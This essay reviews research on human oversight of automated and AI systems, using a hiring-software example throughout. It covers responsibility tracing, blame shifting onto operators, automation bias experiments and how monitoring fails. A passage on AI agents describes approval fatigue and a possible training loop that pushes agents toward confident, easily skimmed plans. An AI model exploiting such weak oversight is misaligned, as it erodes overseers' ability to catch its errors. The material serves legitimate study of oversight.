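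Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant people's moral reasons, and to the facts that matter to those reasons, and would still respond properly if the facts were different. For example, an image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it had learned to look for snow, because most of the wolf photos had snow in the background. It would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Good results alone therefore don't show that a system is tracking the right thing.

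The firm could test its ranking in the same way. Suppose the director ranks people to find applicants who can do the job. Changing only the age on a strong application should leave the score the same, and removing the one skill the job depends on should lower it. If removing that skill barely changes the score but rewriting the CV in a more confident tone does, the software is relying on tone instead of ability. That is the same mistake as relying on snow, even if this year's recruits are good.

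The analyst could run these tests, but someone has to tell her which reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system should track. It could track those of operators, designers, managers or lawmakers, and choosing among them is part of command.

A further ambiguity is whether "reasons" means the reasons people actually have or the ones they ought to have, which Veluwenkamp (2022) set out to resolve in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*. The difference matters in cases like that of a commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon for military advantage. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that such a commander still has the weapon under meaningful human control, and is plainly to blame. A director who picked the software *because* it screens out older people would be in the same position. Control in this sense makes people answerable for what a system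 does, but it doesn't prevent them from doing wrong with it.

Tracing starts from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this idea from one person to everyone who designs or uses a system. At least one of them must be able to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be able to understand that others may rightly hold her responsible for those effects.

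Their example is a pilot whose aircraft has a collision-avoidance system. In a split-second emergency, the standard policy is to let the system steer. The pilot should therefore check before take-off that the system will allow him to do what he ought to do. If he skips the check and the system then prevents him from doing it, he is responsible for having got into that position. But he also has to rely on engineers, mechanics and inspectors, and if one of them was at fault, that person is responsible.

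The recruiter who skipped her training is responsible, like the pilot who skipped the check. If the firm never offered any training, her manager is responsible, and if the software company hid a known weakness, its designers are. A director can therefore be responsible for a ranking she never saw. The people who build the software also have a duty to make it reasonably easy for users to check.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

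*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines who gets blamed for a harm in practice, as opposed to who ought to answer for it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the person nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident, even if that person had little control, and that this protects the technology's reputation.

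One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying emergency cooling water, and over a third of the uranium core melted. Headlines blamed human error. A presidential commission also found systemic problems, but still wrote that the accident would have been minor "except for human failures". The control room had no direct indicator of how much cooling water was in the steam generator tank, and the reading the operators relied on was misleading. Plant managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but had kept the reactor running. By the standards of Sterz and colleagues, the operators had plenty of causal power but very poor epistemic access.

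Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. She points out that under its certification, an autopilot is working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. When a handover goes badly, then, only the pilot can have malfunctioned. A provider of ranking software could shift blame in the same way by promising that recruiters can override any score, so that every unfair score left in place counts as a recruiter's failure to override it.

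The person nearest the machine does not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s the Therac-25, a computerised radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses because of a software error. The press blamed the computer, and people sued the manufacturer. Elish suggests that the technicians escaped blame partly because they could not detect the fault unless patients complained of pain, and partly because investigators had already traced the cause by the time the public heard about the accidents. She picked her cases to illustrate an idea, so they cannot show how often the nearest person is blamed. She was also writing about public perceptions of blame in the United States, not legal liability.

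Her argument should still worry anyone who wants to widen the overseer's role, because a grander job title makes the overseer a better crumple zone. If the firm starts calling its recruiter the "human in command of hiring AI" and changes nothing else, the recruiter has no more control than before but is easier to blame. The director, who chose the system, becomes better protected from blame.

### Should oversight give way to review before adoption?

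Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, thinks the oversight rules are the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies and found two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot do the oversight the policies require. Second, by relying on that oversight anyway, the policies make flawed and controversial algorithms look acceptable, which lets agencies and software vendors escape accountability and shifts the blame to frontline staff.

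Time is a large part of the problem. In *Green*, Hindi (2025) relays his remark to the Financial Times that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. At two minutes a file, a recruiter would need more than 33 hours to check 1,000 applications, which is the work the firm bought the software to avoid. Matthias made much the same point in 2004 about software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist, since nobody would need the machines if an expert could check every one.

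Green would replace reliance on individual overseers with a two-stage institutional review. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review that justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval.

Green's argument only partly counts against human-in-command, because deciding in advance whether to use a system is the core of command. He wants an institution to make that decision instead of an official whose budget may depend on the answer. His criticism applies most strongly to people who have to approve or correct outputs one at a time, but it also applies to the director if she is the only person who reviews her own purchase.

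The proposal has its own limits. Green was writing about governments, and the public can't vote on a furniture maker's recruitment software. The closest equivalent is probably a German works council with a say over selection guidelines. Review before adoption also can't reveal what a system will learn afterwards, so somebody still needs the power to stop it. Sterz and colleagues take Green's evidence seriously, but they note that people did catch a system's errors in some studies. They want to know under what conditions this happens before anyone gives up on oversight.

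### Can several people share command?

Nobody at the hiring firm clearly meets all four conditions for the whole system. One could reply that no single person has to, since the analyst could test the scores, the recruiter could look out for odd cases, and the director could decide what to do about them. Sterz and colleagues allow for this, holding that an overseer and her employer are both responsible for a risk if both had power, knowledge and self-control with regard to it.

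In *Beyond Procedural Compliance*, Xie and Cullen (2025) argue that a whole society should develop the capacity for oversight, through schools, professional training and lifelong learning, because nobody can supervise every decision an AI system makes. They criticise current rules for assuming that people already have the necessary judgement and doing nothing to build it. That criticism seems fair, and it also applies to many company policies. But their paper is theoretical and does not test whether such teaching works. Even if the public became very good at spotting unfair rankings, people would still need someone who was obliged to listen to their complaints.

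Dividing command can also leave nobody responsible. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe programmers who know a weapon's limits well but assume commanders will make the important decisions about its use. The commanders know those decisions are theirs, but they overestimate the weapon. Nobody means any harm, but no one person both understands the weapon and accepts responsibility for it, so tracing fails.

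This could happen at the hiring firm. The software company's engineers know that the ranking works badly for people who have changed careers, but they assume that customers will allow for it. The director knows that she is responsible for recruitment, but she doesn't know about this flaw in the ranking. Appointing three more overseers would help only if one of them told her about it.

So the reply holds only if the person with the power to act gets the information. The engineers could describe the weakness in the instructions, and the analyst could check how many career changers reach an interview and send the director the figure. The director would then know about the problem and that she was responsible for it. The AI Act's duties on instructions and competent staff encourage this, but a firm can comply with both even if the director never reads the analyst's emails.

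### Felt responsibility and the fear of blame

Tracing depends partly on psychology, because the person in charge has to realise that she is responsible for the outcome. Automation may weaken that sense of responsibility. When people do something voluntarily, such as pressing a button that sounds a tone, the action and its effect seem closer together in time than they are. Psychologists call this "intentional binding" and use it as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of causing something to happen.

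Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, measured binding while people supervised a simulated aircraft with different autopilot settings. Binding was strongly related to the level of automation, weakening as the autopilot did more. It was also related to how much control people said they had. *Sense of Control in Supervision Tasks of Automated Systems* (2012), a review by the same research group, interprets this as a sign that automation changes the nature of human work as well as taking over some of it.

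The experiment bears on the monitor's situation because its participants supervised an automated system but had no say over whether to have an autopilot. It also measured a feeling, which can differ from actual responsibility. A supervisor can feel detached from a crash she could easily have prevented, or feel terrible about one she could not have prevented.

Designers may be able to restore an operator's sense of control without giving the operator any more power. Le Goff, Rey and colleagues, in *Agency modulates interactions with automation technologies*, start from the idea that telling operators what a system is about to do could restore an appropriate sense of control. That may well be useful in a cockpit, where the pilot can take over. But if a recruiter has no way to stop the software, a message that it is about to reject 412 people will only make her feel more responsible for the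 rejections.

An overseer may also hesitate to use her power if she expects others to blame her for it. Imagine a radiologist whose AI software flags a brain bleed on a scan. She looks, disagrees and sends the patient home, and the software turns out to have been right. If the patient sues, his lawyer can point out that the software flagged the bleed. If the software had missed it too, the lawyer would not have that argument, although the radiologist would have made the same mistake.

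If staff expect more blame for overriding the system than for following it, their safest course is to follow it. Sterz and colleagues raise a similar concern about requiring overseers to file a report after every override, because an overseer who doubts she can justify an override may leave a bad result alone.

### How far responsibility should widen

The arguments support the rule that a person's responsibility should widen only as far as her power, information and time do. If the firm wants its recruiter to answer for the fairness of the ranking, it would have to let her send a ranking back, show her who drops out at each stage, and give her time to look. With four hours a week, at two minutes a file, she can read 120 of the 1,000 applications. She can reasonably answer for those 120 and for reporting any pattern she finds in them, but not for the other 880.

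Applied carelessly, the rule would let a director avoid responsibility by never asking for the figures on older applicants. But she has the power to order those figures and to pay someone to spend a week on them, so she is responsible for whatever she could have found out with reasonable effort, just as the pilot is responsible for the check he skipped. The recruiter has no such power, so if nobody shows her the figures, her ignorance is a good excuse.

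## Experiments on people who monitor automated systems

Holding a recruiter responsible for the 120 applications she has time to read assumes that she would notice if the software had ranked one of them badly. Psychologists have studied people in similar positions for decades, mostly in cockpits and control rooms, and have often found that a machine that is nearly always right is hard to monitor.

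### The ironies of automation

The classic explanation comes from *Ironies of Automation* (1983) by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London. She wrote about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a person stood by for emergencies. Her argument draws on other people's studies, not on an experiment of her own.

Engineers automate what they can and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the controls and taking over when something goes wrong. Automation erodes the skills that both jobs need. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, whereas a beginner overshoots and the output swings back and forth. Physical skills fade without practice, so a veteran who has spent a long time watching may handle the controls like a beginner. She also takes over only when something is wrong, which is when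 the job requires more skill than usual.

Knowledge fades in the same way. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation of operators would never acquire those skills. Operators also need a sense of what the process is currently doing, which takes time to develop. Some came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get it. An operator who has to react to an alarm at once doesn't have that time.

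Earlier research on vigilance had found that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. Plants sometimes made operators write the readings in a log to keep them attentive, but people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are, much as a recruiter can tick "reviewed" 200 times without paying attention.

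Bainbridge thought the most serious problem was that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, and then gives the operator what she called the impossible task of checking those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than the operator can, and does it faster, the operator cannot follow its reasoning as it happens and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. If the operator's judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear why it should be good enough to judge the result.

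That seems a little too strong for hiring. A recruiter may have no idea how the software combined hundreds of details into a score, but she can still see that something is odd when a nurse with 20 years' experience comes 900th for a nursing job. Checking an answer is often easier than working it out. But to check, she has to remember what a good application looks like, which will get harder every year if the software does most of the reading.

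### Complacency and automation bias

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested part of this in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993). They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a desktop computer for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine looked for malfunctions. The routine missed some, which the participants had to catch themselves. Its detection rate stayed high or stayed low for some participants, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

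After about 20 minutes, people monitoring an automated routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures than people monitoring one whose reliability kept changing. Parasuraman and colleagues described this as the first empirical evidence of complacency's effect on performance. The constant group included people whose routine was consistently unreliable, so predictability may reduce attention even when the automation performs poorly.

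However, when people had nothing to do except monitor, they caught failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do. The firm's analyst may do quite well if watching one dashboard is her only task for the afternoon, but a recruiter who checks rankings between interviews and phone calls is working under the conditions that produced complacency. This is also a partial answer to Bainbridge, although malfunctions are presumably much more frequent in a half-hour laboratory session than in a well-run plant.

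Complacency is closely related to automation bias, which leads to two kinds of mistake. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system did not alert her, as when a radiologist skims a scan that the AI has not flagged and misses a brain bleed. In an error of commission, she follows wrong advice, for example by treating a healthy patient because the AI flagged a bleed that isn't there. Relying on a good system is not a bias in itself. A radiologist who examined every unflagged scan as closely as a flagged one would read far fewer scans, and some patients would be harmed by the wait.

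Other experiments have varied how much of the work the machine does. A pooled analysis of 18 of them, published in 2014, reported rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no relationship. More automation went with better performance while everything worked (0.51), but with worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to do the task by hand (−0.34). People with more automation also tended to know less about what was going on (−0.29). However, only five of the nine experiments that measured recovery from a breakdown found that more automation made recovery worse.

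The trade-off was much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation with recovery was −0.90, though this figure comes from at most six experiments. The hiring firm could buy software that extracts each applicant's qualifications and leaves the comparison to recruiters, or software that tells recruiters whom to interview. If the pattern carries over to hiring, recruiters would cope much better with a failure of the extraction software, because they would still be comparing applicants themselves. The person monitoring the software normally has no say in which kind the firm buys.

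### Fair and unfair advice

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested oversight on people who hire or lend for a living. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play applicants. Each applicant simulated doing a job by adding up sets of four numbers for five minutes. They also received a loan that tripled in value and decided how much to pay back, as if repaying a bank.

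The researchers then trained AI models to predict who would do well. A "generic" AI used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. A "fair" AI left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from over 91% to under 85%.

Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had the fair AI's advice and a third had the generic AI's. Before choosing, they all said what kinds of applicant they preferred. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed, so they had a reason to take good advice. The researchers told people with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

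Even so, the professionals followed the discriminatory AI just as readily as the fair one, though they followed neither very closely. When the AI rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most of them would have earned significantly more by always following its recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore report "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than the automation bias one might have expected.

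The advice still shifted their choices. Without AI, the professionals somewhat favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the gender difference disappeared, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic AI, which strongly favoured men and also favoured Germans, they discriminated against women and Italians. People can distrust an AI and still discriminate because of it, since these results are averages over thousands of choices. Someone who ignores most of the advice can follow it often enough to change the average.

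Participants' own preferences also affected their choices. Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians preferred Italian ones, and people who said they liked a certain type of applicant chose more of that type. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that overseers overrode the fair AI to favour the people they liked and followed the generic AI more when it agreed with them. But personal preferences had about the same influence in all three groups, including the one without AI. The effects of the AI's recommendations and the overseer's preferences seem simply to have added up. The fair AI didn't help prejudiced people discriminate more precisely, as the researchers had worried it might, and it didn't restrain them either.

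In follow-up interviews, 13 of the professionals said they saw themselves as representing their employer and were not willing to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer advice on when to override an AI. They also pointed out that they never found out whether their decisions had been right, which makes it very hard to learn when to trust the software.

EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Joint Research Centre's summary of its experiment, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The experiment supports that conclusion well. The summary also recommends replacing reliance on individual overseers with an integrated system of technical measures, training and guidelines. The researchers did not test such a system, though the advice may be good.

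### When review adds errors

An overseer wary of the software can also do damage by overriding it when it is right. Suppose that the hiring firm's software ranks 1,000 applicants and gets 20 badly wrong. A reviewer checks every ranking, catches half of the wrong ones and overrides 5% of the correct ones. These numbers are invented, but a reviewer with these error rates wouldn't be especially careless.

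| | Wrong before review | What the reviewer does | Wrong after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 wrong rankings | 20 | Corrects 10 | 10 |
| 980 correct rankings | 0 | Overrides 49 | 49 |
| All 1,000 | 20 | Makes 59 overrides | 59 |

Her review nearly triples the number of errors, from 20 to 59. She fixes ten mistakes and leaves 95% of the correct rankings alone, but there are so many correct rankings that changing the other 5% adds 49 errors.

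To break even, she would have to spoil no more rankings than she repairs. She repairs 10, and 10 out of 980 is about 1%. If she wrongly overrides more than 1% of the correct rankings, the firm ends up with more errors than it would have had without her. In general, if *e* is the share of rankings that the software gets wrong, *c* the share of those that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of correct rankings that she wrongly overrides, review reduces the number of errors only when

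*f* < *c* × *e* / (1 − *e*)

With *c* at 0.5 and *e* at 0.02, the right-hand side is 0.0102. Even if she caught all 20 errors, she could overturn only about 2% of the correct rankings before her review did more harm than good. The same reviewer, who catches 50% of errors and overturns 5% of correct rankings, would be useful if the software got more than about 91 rankings in 1,000 wrong. So if a firm improves its software without retraining its reviewers, reviews that used to help can start to do harm.

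This calculation treats every error as equally bad, which is often unrealistic. The reviewer makes 49 new errors and fixes 10, so her work is still worthwhile if each error she fixes would have done at least 4.9 times as much harm as each one she adds. That is easy to believe in radiology, where a missed brain bleed can kill someone and a false alarm may lead only to another scan. In hiring, the difference in harm depends on the errors. Rejecting a strong applicant because she took a year off to care for a parent is much worse than inviting a slightly weaker one to an interview.

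The firm could also change overrides so that they only send the application to a colleague for a proper reading. The reviewer's 59 overrides would then lead to 59 second readings, about ten hours' work at ten minutes each, and most of the 49 mistakes might never reach an applicant. Somebody with authority over staff and procedures would have to approve the change, because a reviewer can't usually assign work to her colleagues.

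### What a monitor needs

A reviewer who becomes more suspicious will catch more of the wrong rankings but also overturn more of the correct ones. To do better on both, she needs better information. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, treats monitoring as this kind of problem, which it calls signal detection.

In its framework, monitoring can succeed only if signs of trouble are available to the overseer, she notices them, and she interprets them correctly. To intervene, she must also be able to act, and the action must be feasible in the circumstances. These last two preconditions build on the work of Sterz and colleagues.

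The framework also distinguishes three goals for an overseer. The easiest is to take over when the system fails. A harder one is to spot its errors. The hardest is for the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone, which requires the person to leave good outputs unchanged. The reviewer of the 1,000 rankings spots errors but fails at this last goal.

An appendix applies the framework to a firm that uses AI to transcribe recorded video interviews and then rate applicants' suitability from 0 to 100. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, and those errors can lower their scores. Under the framework, a hiring manager checks individual applicants, using a tool that warns her about bad audio. A technician looks at scores across groups, and a compliance officer decides whether a reported problem is a fairness issue.

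This division of labour makes sense because the manager and the technician see different evidence of unfairness. The manager may notice one garbled transcript but would struggle to see that applicants with a certain accent score eight points lower on average. The technician can see that gap but may not know what caused it. In the example, the technician and the compliance officer also have the power to stop the AI, which goes further than technical monitoring. But filling in the template exposed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

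The paper that proposes this framework tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis to see whether people could fill it in usefully. It did not measure whether the framework prevents harm.

### AI agents and fading skills

AI agents make the monitor's job harder because they carry out many steps on their own. Suppose the hiring firm's agent reads the applications, searches for more information about people, writes to referees and books interviews. A recruiter overseeing it has to follow its plan, the tools it uses and its messages, which may appear faster than she can read.

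Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents wear down the people who oversee them. Users who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention, a problem known as "approval fatigue". They also get less practice at the work itself. The paper sums this up as "oversight degrades the overseer", which is essentially Bainbridge's argument applied to AI agents.

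Mitchell and colleagues collected no new data, and the studies they cite vary in how directly they bear on oversight. Some closely related evidence shows that experienced programmers who oversee coding agents have taken shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early findings that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity. These findings are less relevant because writing an essay with AI is different from checking an agent's work. The evidence that using AI can weaken skills is stronger than the evidence that overseeing it does, although people who work with agents often both use and oversee them.

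The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Companies often use people's approvals to train or evaluate their systems. If a tired recruiter approves any plan that sounds confident, training may push the agent towards confident plans that are easy to skim, which will make her even less careful. This could happen without anyone intending it. The loop is plausible, but the paper does not demonstrate it in a working system.

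One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that using an agent differs from evaluating a page found through a search engine, because the user has to authorise actions while keeping track of a long plan. They also think that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Agents do differ from search engines in this way, but nobody knows yet how well people will adapt to them after several years.

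They suggest that the recruiter write down her own view of an applicant before she sees the software's score, so that it doesn't anchor her judgement. She could also regularly assess some applications without AI to keep her skills up. The firm could schedule breaks, rotate people between tasks, make sure that nobody approves output they benefit from, and stop rewarding recruiters for the number of files they get through. Most of these measures are up to the employer, since a recruiter can't abolish her own productivity target. Some also have drawbacks. Software that tracks how quickly a recruiter approves output might reveal fatigue, but it is also workplace surveillance, and her manager could use it against her.

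Another proposal is to plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. Bainbridge warned against something similar in 1983, because operators would stop trusting a computer that was deliberately made to fail more often. The 1993 flight simulation gives some support for planting errors, since people stayed more alert when the automation's reliability kept changing. If a firm planted errors only occasionally and revealed each one straight afterwards, a recruiter might stay alert without deciding that the software is bad. But a recruiter who becomes too suspicious could start wrongly overriding the software, as happened with so much damage in the 1,000 rankings.

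### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of these experiments were short, and the stakes were low. Participants in the flight simulation spent a total of two hours on it. Students took part in 14 of the 18 pooled experiments, and only three used experts. Expertise did not seem to change the trade-off, but with so few experts it would be hard to tell, and other researchers doubt that the pooled results apply to complex workplaces at all. The Joint Research Centre recruited professionals, but they earned about €5 each for choosing between strangers whose task was to add up numbers. A recruiter at work can telephone applicants and is also under pressure from a manager to fill the vacancy quickly.

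These limits could bias the results in either direction. Real overseers have more at stake and may try harder. But they also have to stay attentive for years, and serious failures may be so rare that they never see one, so experiments may well overstate how well people monitor real systems.

Despite these limits, the results give strong reason not to rely on monitoring alone. People missed failures under ordinary conditions, when the machine was predictable and they had other work to do. Professionals who knew that an AI might lead them to discriminate were still influenced by it. If a firm's only protection against unfair rankings is a busy recruiter who can override them, it should expect many unfair rankings to get through. Monitoring can still help, especially if the monitor has no other duties and gets good information.

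None of these experiments put a human in command, so we can't conclude from them that one would do better. The closest evidence comes from the Joint Research Centre's study, where gender discrimination depended heavily on which AI the researchers gave people. In a firm, someone like the personnel director would choose the AI, and might prefer the more accurate one even though it discriminates, much as the professionals in the interviews put their employer's interests first.

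To compare the two roles directly, researchers would have to give two groups the same software, let one group only monitor it and the other also change or drop it, and then count the people each group treated unfairly. The second group would not necessarily do better. A director who can change or drop the software, but gets monthly reports that the ranking is working well, has as little to react to as someone monitoring a display, and after two years she may read only the first page.

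## Experiments that give people more say over the system

Researchers have so far given people only parts of the personnel director's job, adding one power at a time. They have let people set a machine's goals, choose how much it does, adjust its output or help to design it. They have also told people that they would have to answer for the result. Each of these is part of human-in-command oversight, and people do not always do better with more of it.

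### Giving orders at different levels

*Using Delegation as an Architecture for Adaptive Automation* (Miller, 2005) describes delegation as handing over a task, some authority to decide how to do it, and resources such as money or equipment. The task can be broad or narrow. For example, a manager who has to be in Los Angeles on Monday can tell an assistant only that, or can also specify the booking website, a non-stop flight, a car and a hotel. People can delegate to a machine in the same way.

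Miller and Parasuraman (2007), in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, proposed controls modelled on a sports team's playbook. A captain who calls a play sets a goal and a range of acceptable moves, and the players work out the rest. This only works if everyone knows the plays, so the operator and the software need a shared model that breaks the task into smaller ones.

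One of Miller's plays is "Overfly target", in which a drone flies close to a target and photographs it. An operator in a hurry can call the whole play and let the software choose the aircraft and the route. If she has information that the software lacks, such as where the weather is bad, she can set each waypoint herself.

Miller also lists seven degrees of authority that a supervisor can give a subordinate. Here is what they would mean for software that books the hiring firm's interviews:

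| Authority | What the software may do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Decide and act without telling anyone | Books the interviews |
| Inform | Decide and act, but report it | Books them and sends the recruiter a list |
| Override | Act unless a person steps in | Books them unless she objects |
| Approval | Make a plan and wait for permission | Proposes a timetable, and books it once she agrees |
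| Recommend | Suggest a plan and leave the decision to her | Suggests times, and she decides who books them |
| Monitor | Watch her work and comment on it | Points out that she has booked one room twice |
| None | Nothing | She uses a paper diary |

A supervisor can mix these, for example by giving the software full authority over rooms but letting it only recommend dates. Much of the debate about oversight concerns which row a person should be in, but someone in command can choose the row. The 2005 playbooks let operators give broader or narrower orders, and Miller was proposing to let them also choose how much authority the software had.

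*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple playbook in RoboFlag, a simulated game of capture the flag. Participants supervised up to eight robots against an equal number of opponents. Depending on the interface, they could call plays, steer robots by setting waypoints, or do both.

In the first of three experiments, the playbook helped people win more often and finish sooner when they could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, they did best when they could mix plays with manual control, although they reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces, and people did better with the flexible ones when they had four robots but not when they had eight.

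Deciding how to give an order takes effort, so people with eight robots may have had no attention left for it. If so, a recruiter who can set separate rules for each vacancy might use that power well with four vacancies but hardly at all with 40.

The evidence for playbooks was thin at the time, as some of the people who developed the idea acknowledged. *Adaptive Delegation Interfaces (ADI) for Improved Situation Awareness* (Freedy, Weltman and colleagues, 2007), which Parasuraman co-wrote, reported that a fairly simple game had only partly validated the concept. It called for tests in realistic scenarios and warned that delegation might increase mental workload or make people slow to switch between tasks. RoboFlag also covers only part of command, because its players decided how to use their robots in each situation but not whether to have them.

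### Who decides when the machine takes over

Engineers call automation "adaptive" if the system changes how much it does, and "adaptable" if the operator does. Miller and Parasuraman preferred adaptable automation, but it has not clearly produced better results. In one experiment, 36 people trained for three hours on a simulated industrial process and then ran it for four hours, part of the time in loud noise. Some chose the level of automation themselves, while for others the system switched levels in response to events or to their performance.

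No group clearly performed better than the others. But the people who chose for themselves managed the process more actively and felt more confident. People whose system took work away when they did it badly reported more workload, fatigue and anxiety.

Operators who can choose a level don't necessarily change it often. A pooled analysis of five experiments with 154 people, who could choose among up to six levels, found that about 95% had a clear favourite and used it more than half the time. They preferred intermediate levels to very high or very low ones. A director with the same power might also choose a setting in the first week and never change it, which becomes a problem when the software changes.

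### Adjusting the output

The best-known experiments on letting people change a system's output are about forecasting. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked why people reject algorithms that forecast better than they do, and whether a little control would change their minds.

In the first study, 288 people estimated how 20 high-school students had ranked in a maths test, based on nine facts about each student. They could use a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average, and they earned more if their final estimates were accurate. When they had to choose between their own forecasts and the model's unaltered ones, only 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of its forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it. When they could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount, 73% chose it.

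The second study, with 816 people online, varied the size of the permitted adjustment:

| Permitted adjustment | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
| None | 47% |
| Up to 2 percentiles | 68% |
| Up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Up to 10 percentiles | 71% |

People who could adjust the model's forecasts were more accurate, because more of them used the model. In a third study, Dietvorst and colleagues found that this also made people more satisfied and more likely to believe the model forecast better than they did.

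This is encouraging for anyone who wants people to use a good algorithm, but it also suggests that overseers can be satisfied without having real control. An adjustment of 2 percentiles can't correct a serious mistake. If the model puts a student at the 40th percentile who belongs at the 80th, a person can move her only to the 42nd. Similarly, if the hiring firm let its recruiters move every applicant up or down by two places, they might well feel much better about the ranking, but they could move an applicant ranked 900th up only to 898th.

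A tight limit may also block the most useful corrections. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) describes a 2009 analysis of demand forecasts at four supply-chain companies, in which small adjustments tended to make forecasts worse and larger ones tended to improve them. This may be because people make large changes when they have information the model lacks, such as a shop's plans for a sale, and small ones out of habit.

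The people who couldn't adjust the model could still decide whether to use it, which is a power that belongs to command. In the first study, about two-thirds of them decided against it, and their group made worse forecasts and earned less money as a result. A director's decision would be different, because these people were choosing only for themselves and only accuracy was at stake. Still, the result suggests that people with the power to reject a system may reject a good one.

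### Answering for the result

Someone in command is also accountable for what the system does. To see whether being accountable makes people more careful, psychologists have used a simulated flight in which students keep a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid tells them when something needs attention. The students know the aid can be wrong and the gauges are always right.

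The task reliably produces automation bias. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes a version with 80 students in which the aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students who had the aid missed 2.4 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.2. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, students followed it about four times out of six, although the other instruments contradicted it. Students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to 89 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

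In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then made students accountable for different things. Students who had to answer for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. Accountability for something narrower, such as responding quickly, did not have this effect. A firm that judges its recruiter by how many files she closes in a day is therefore unlikely to reduce her automation bias.

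It is less clear that imposing accountability works on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed it on airline pilots in a simulator, and it made no significant difference. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, and the team's *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (1996) reports the same pattern among students. The researchers made the pilot comparison after the fact, so it can't show that feeling accountable caused the checking, since conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

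A later experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, had 52 students identify targets in simulated combat with an aid that was 60% or 80% reliable. Students with the less reliable aid made more mistakes, but holding students accountable eliminated that difference.

Every task in these experiments had a correct answer, and participants had the instruments or images they needed to find it. But when a recruiter rejects applicants, her manager may never learn whether they would have been any good. He may therefore hold her accountable for overriding the software instead, which would only encourage her to follow it.

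### A say before the system arrives

In the experiments described so far, participants had to work with a system that somebody else had designed. Milanez (2025) studied what happens when workers help to shape the system first. Her OECD working paper, *Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management*, reports a laboratory experiment with workers in three German manufacturing firms.

The participants used a simulation of an algorithmic management system. Changes to its design could raise or lower the firm's productivity and the quality of the workers' jobs. Workers, managers and works council representatives consulted each other about the design and agreed on a version that improved job quality and, in their judgement, preserved the firm's productivity gains.

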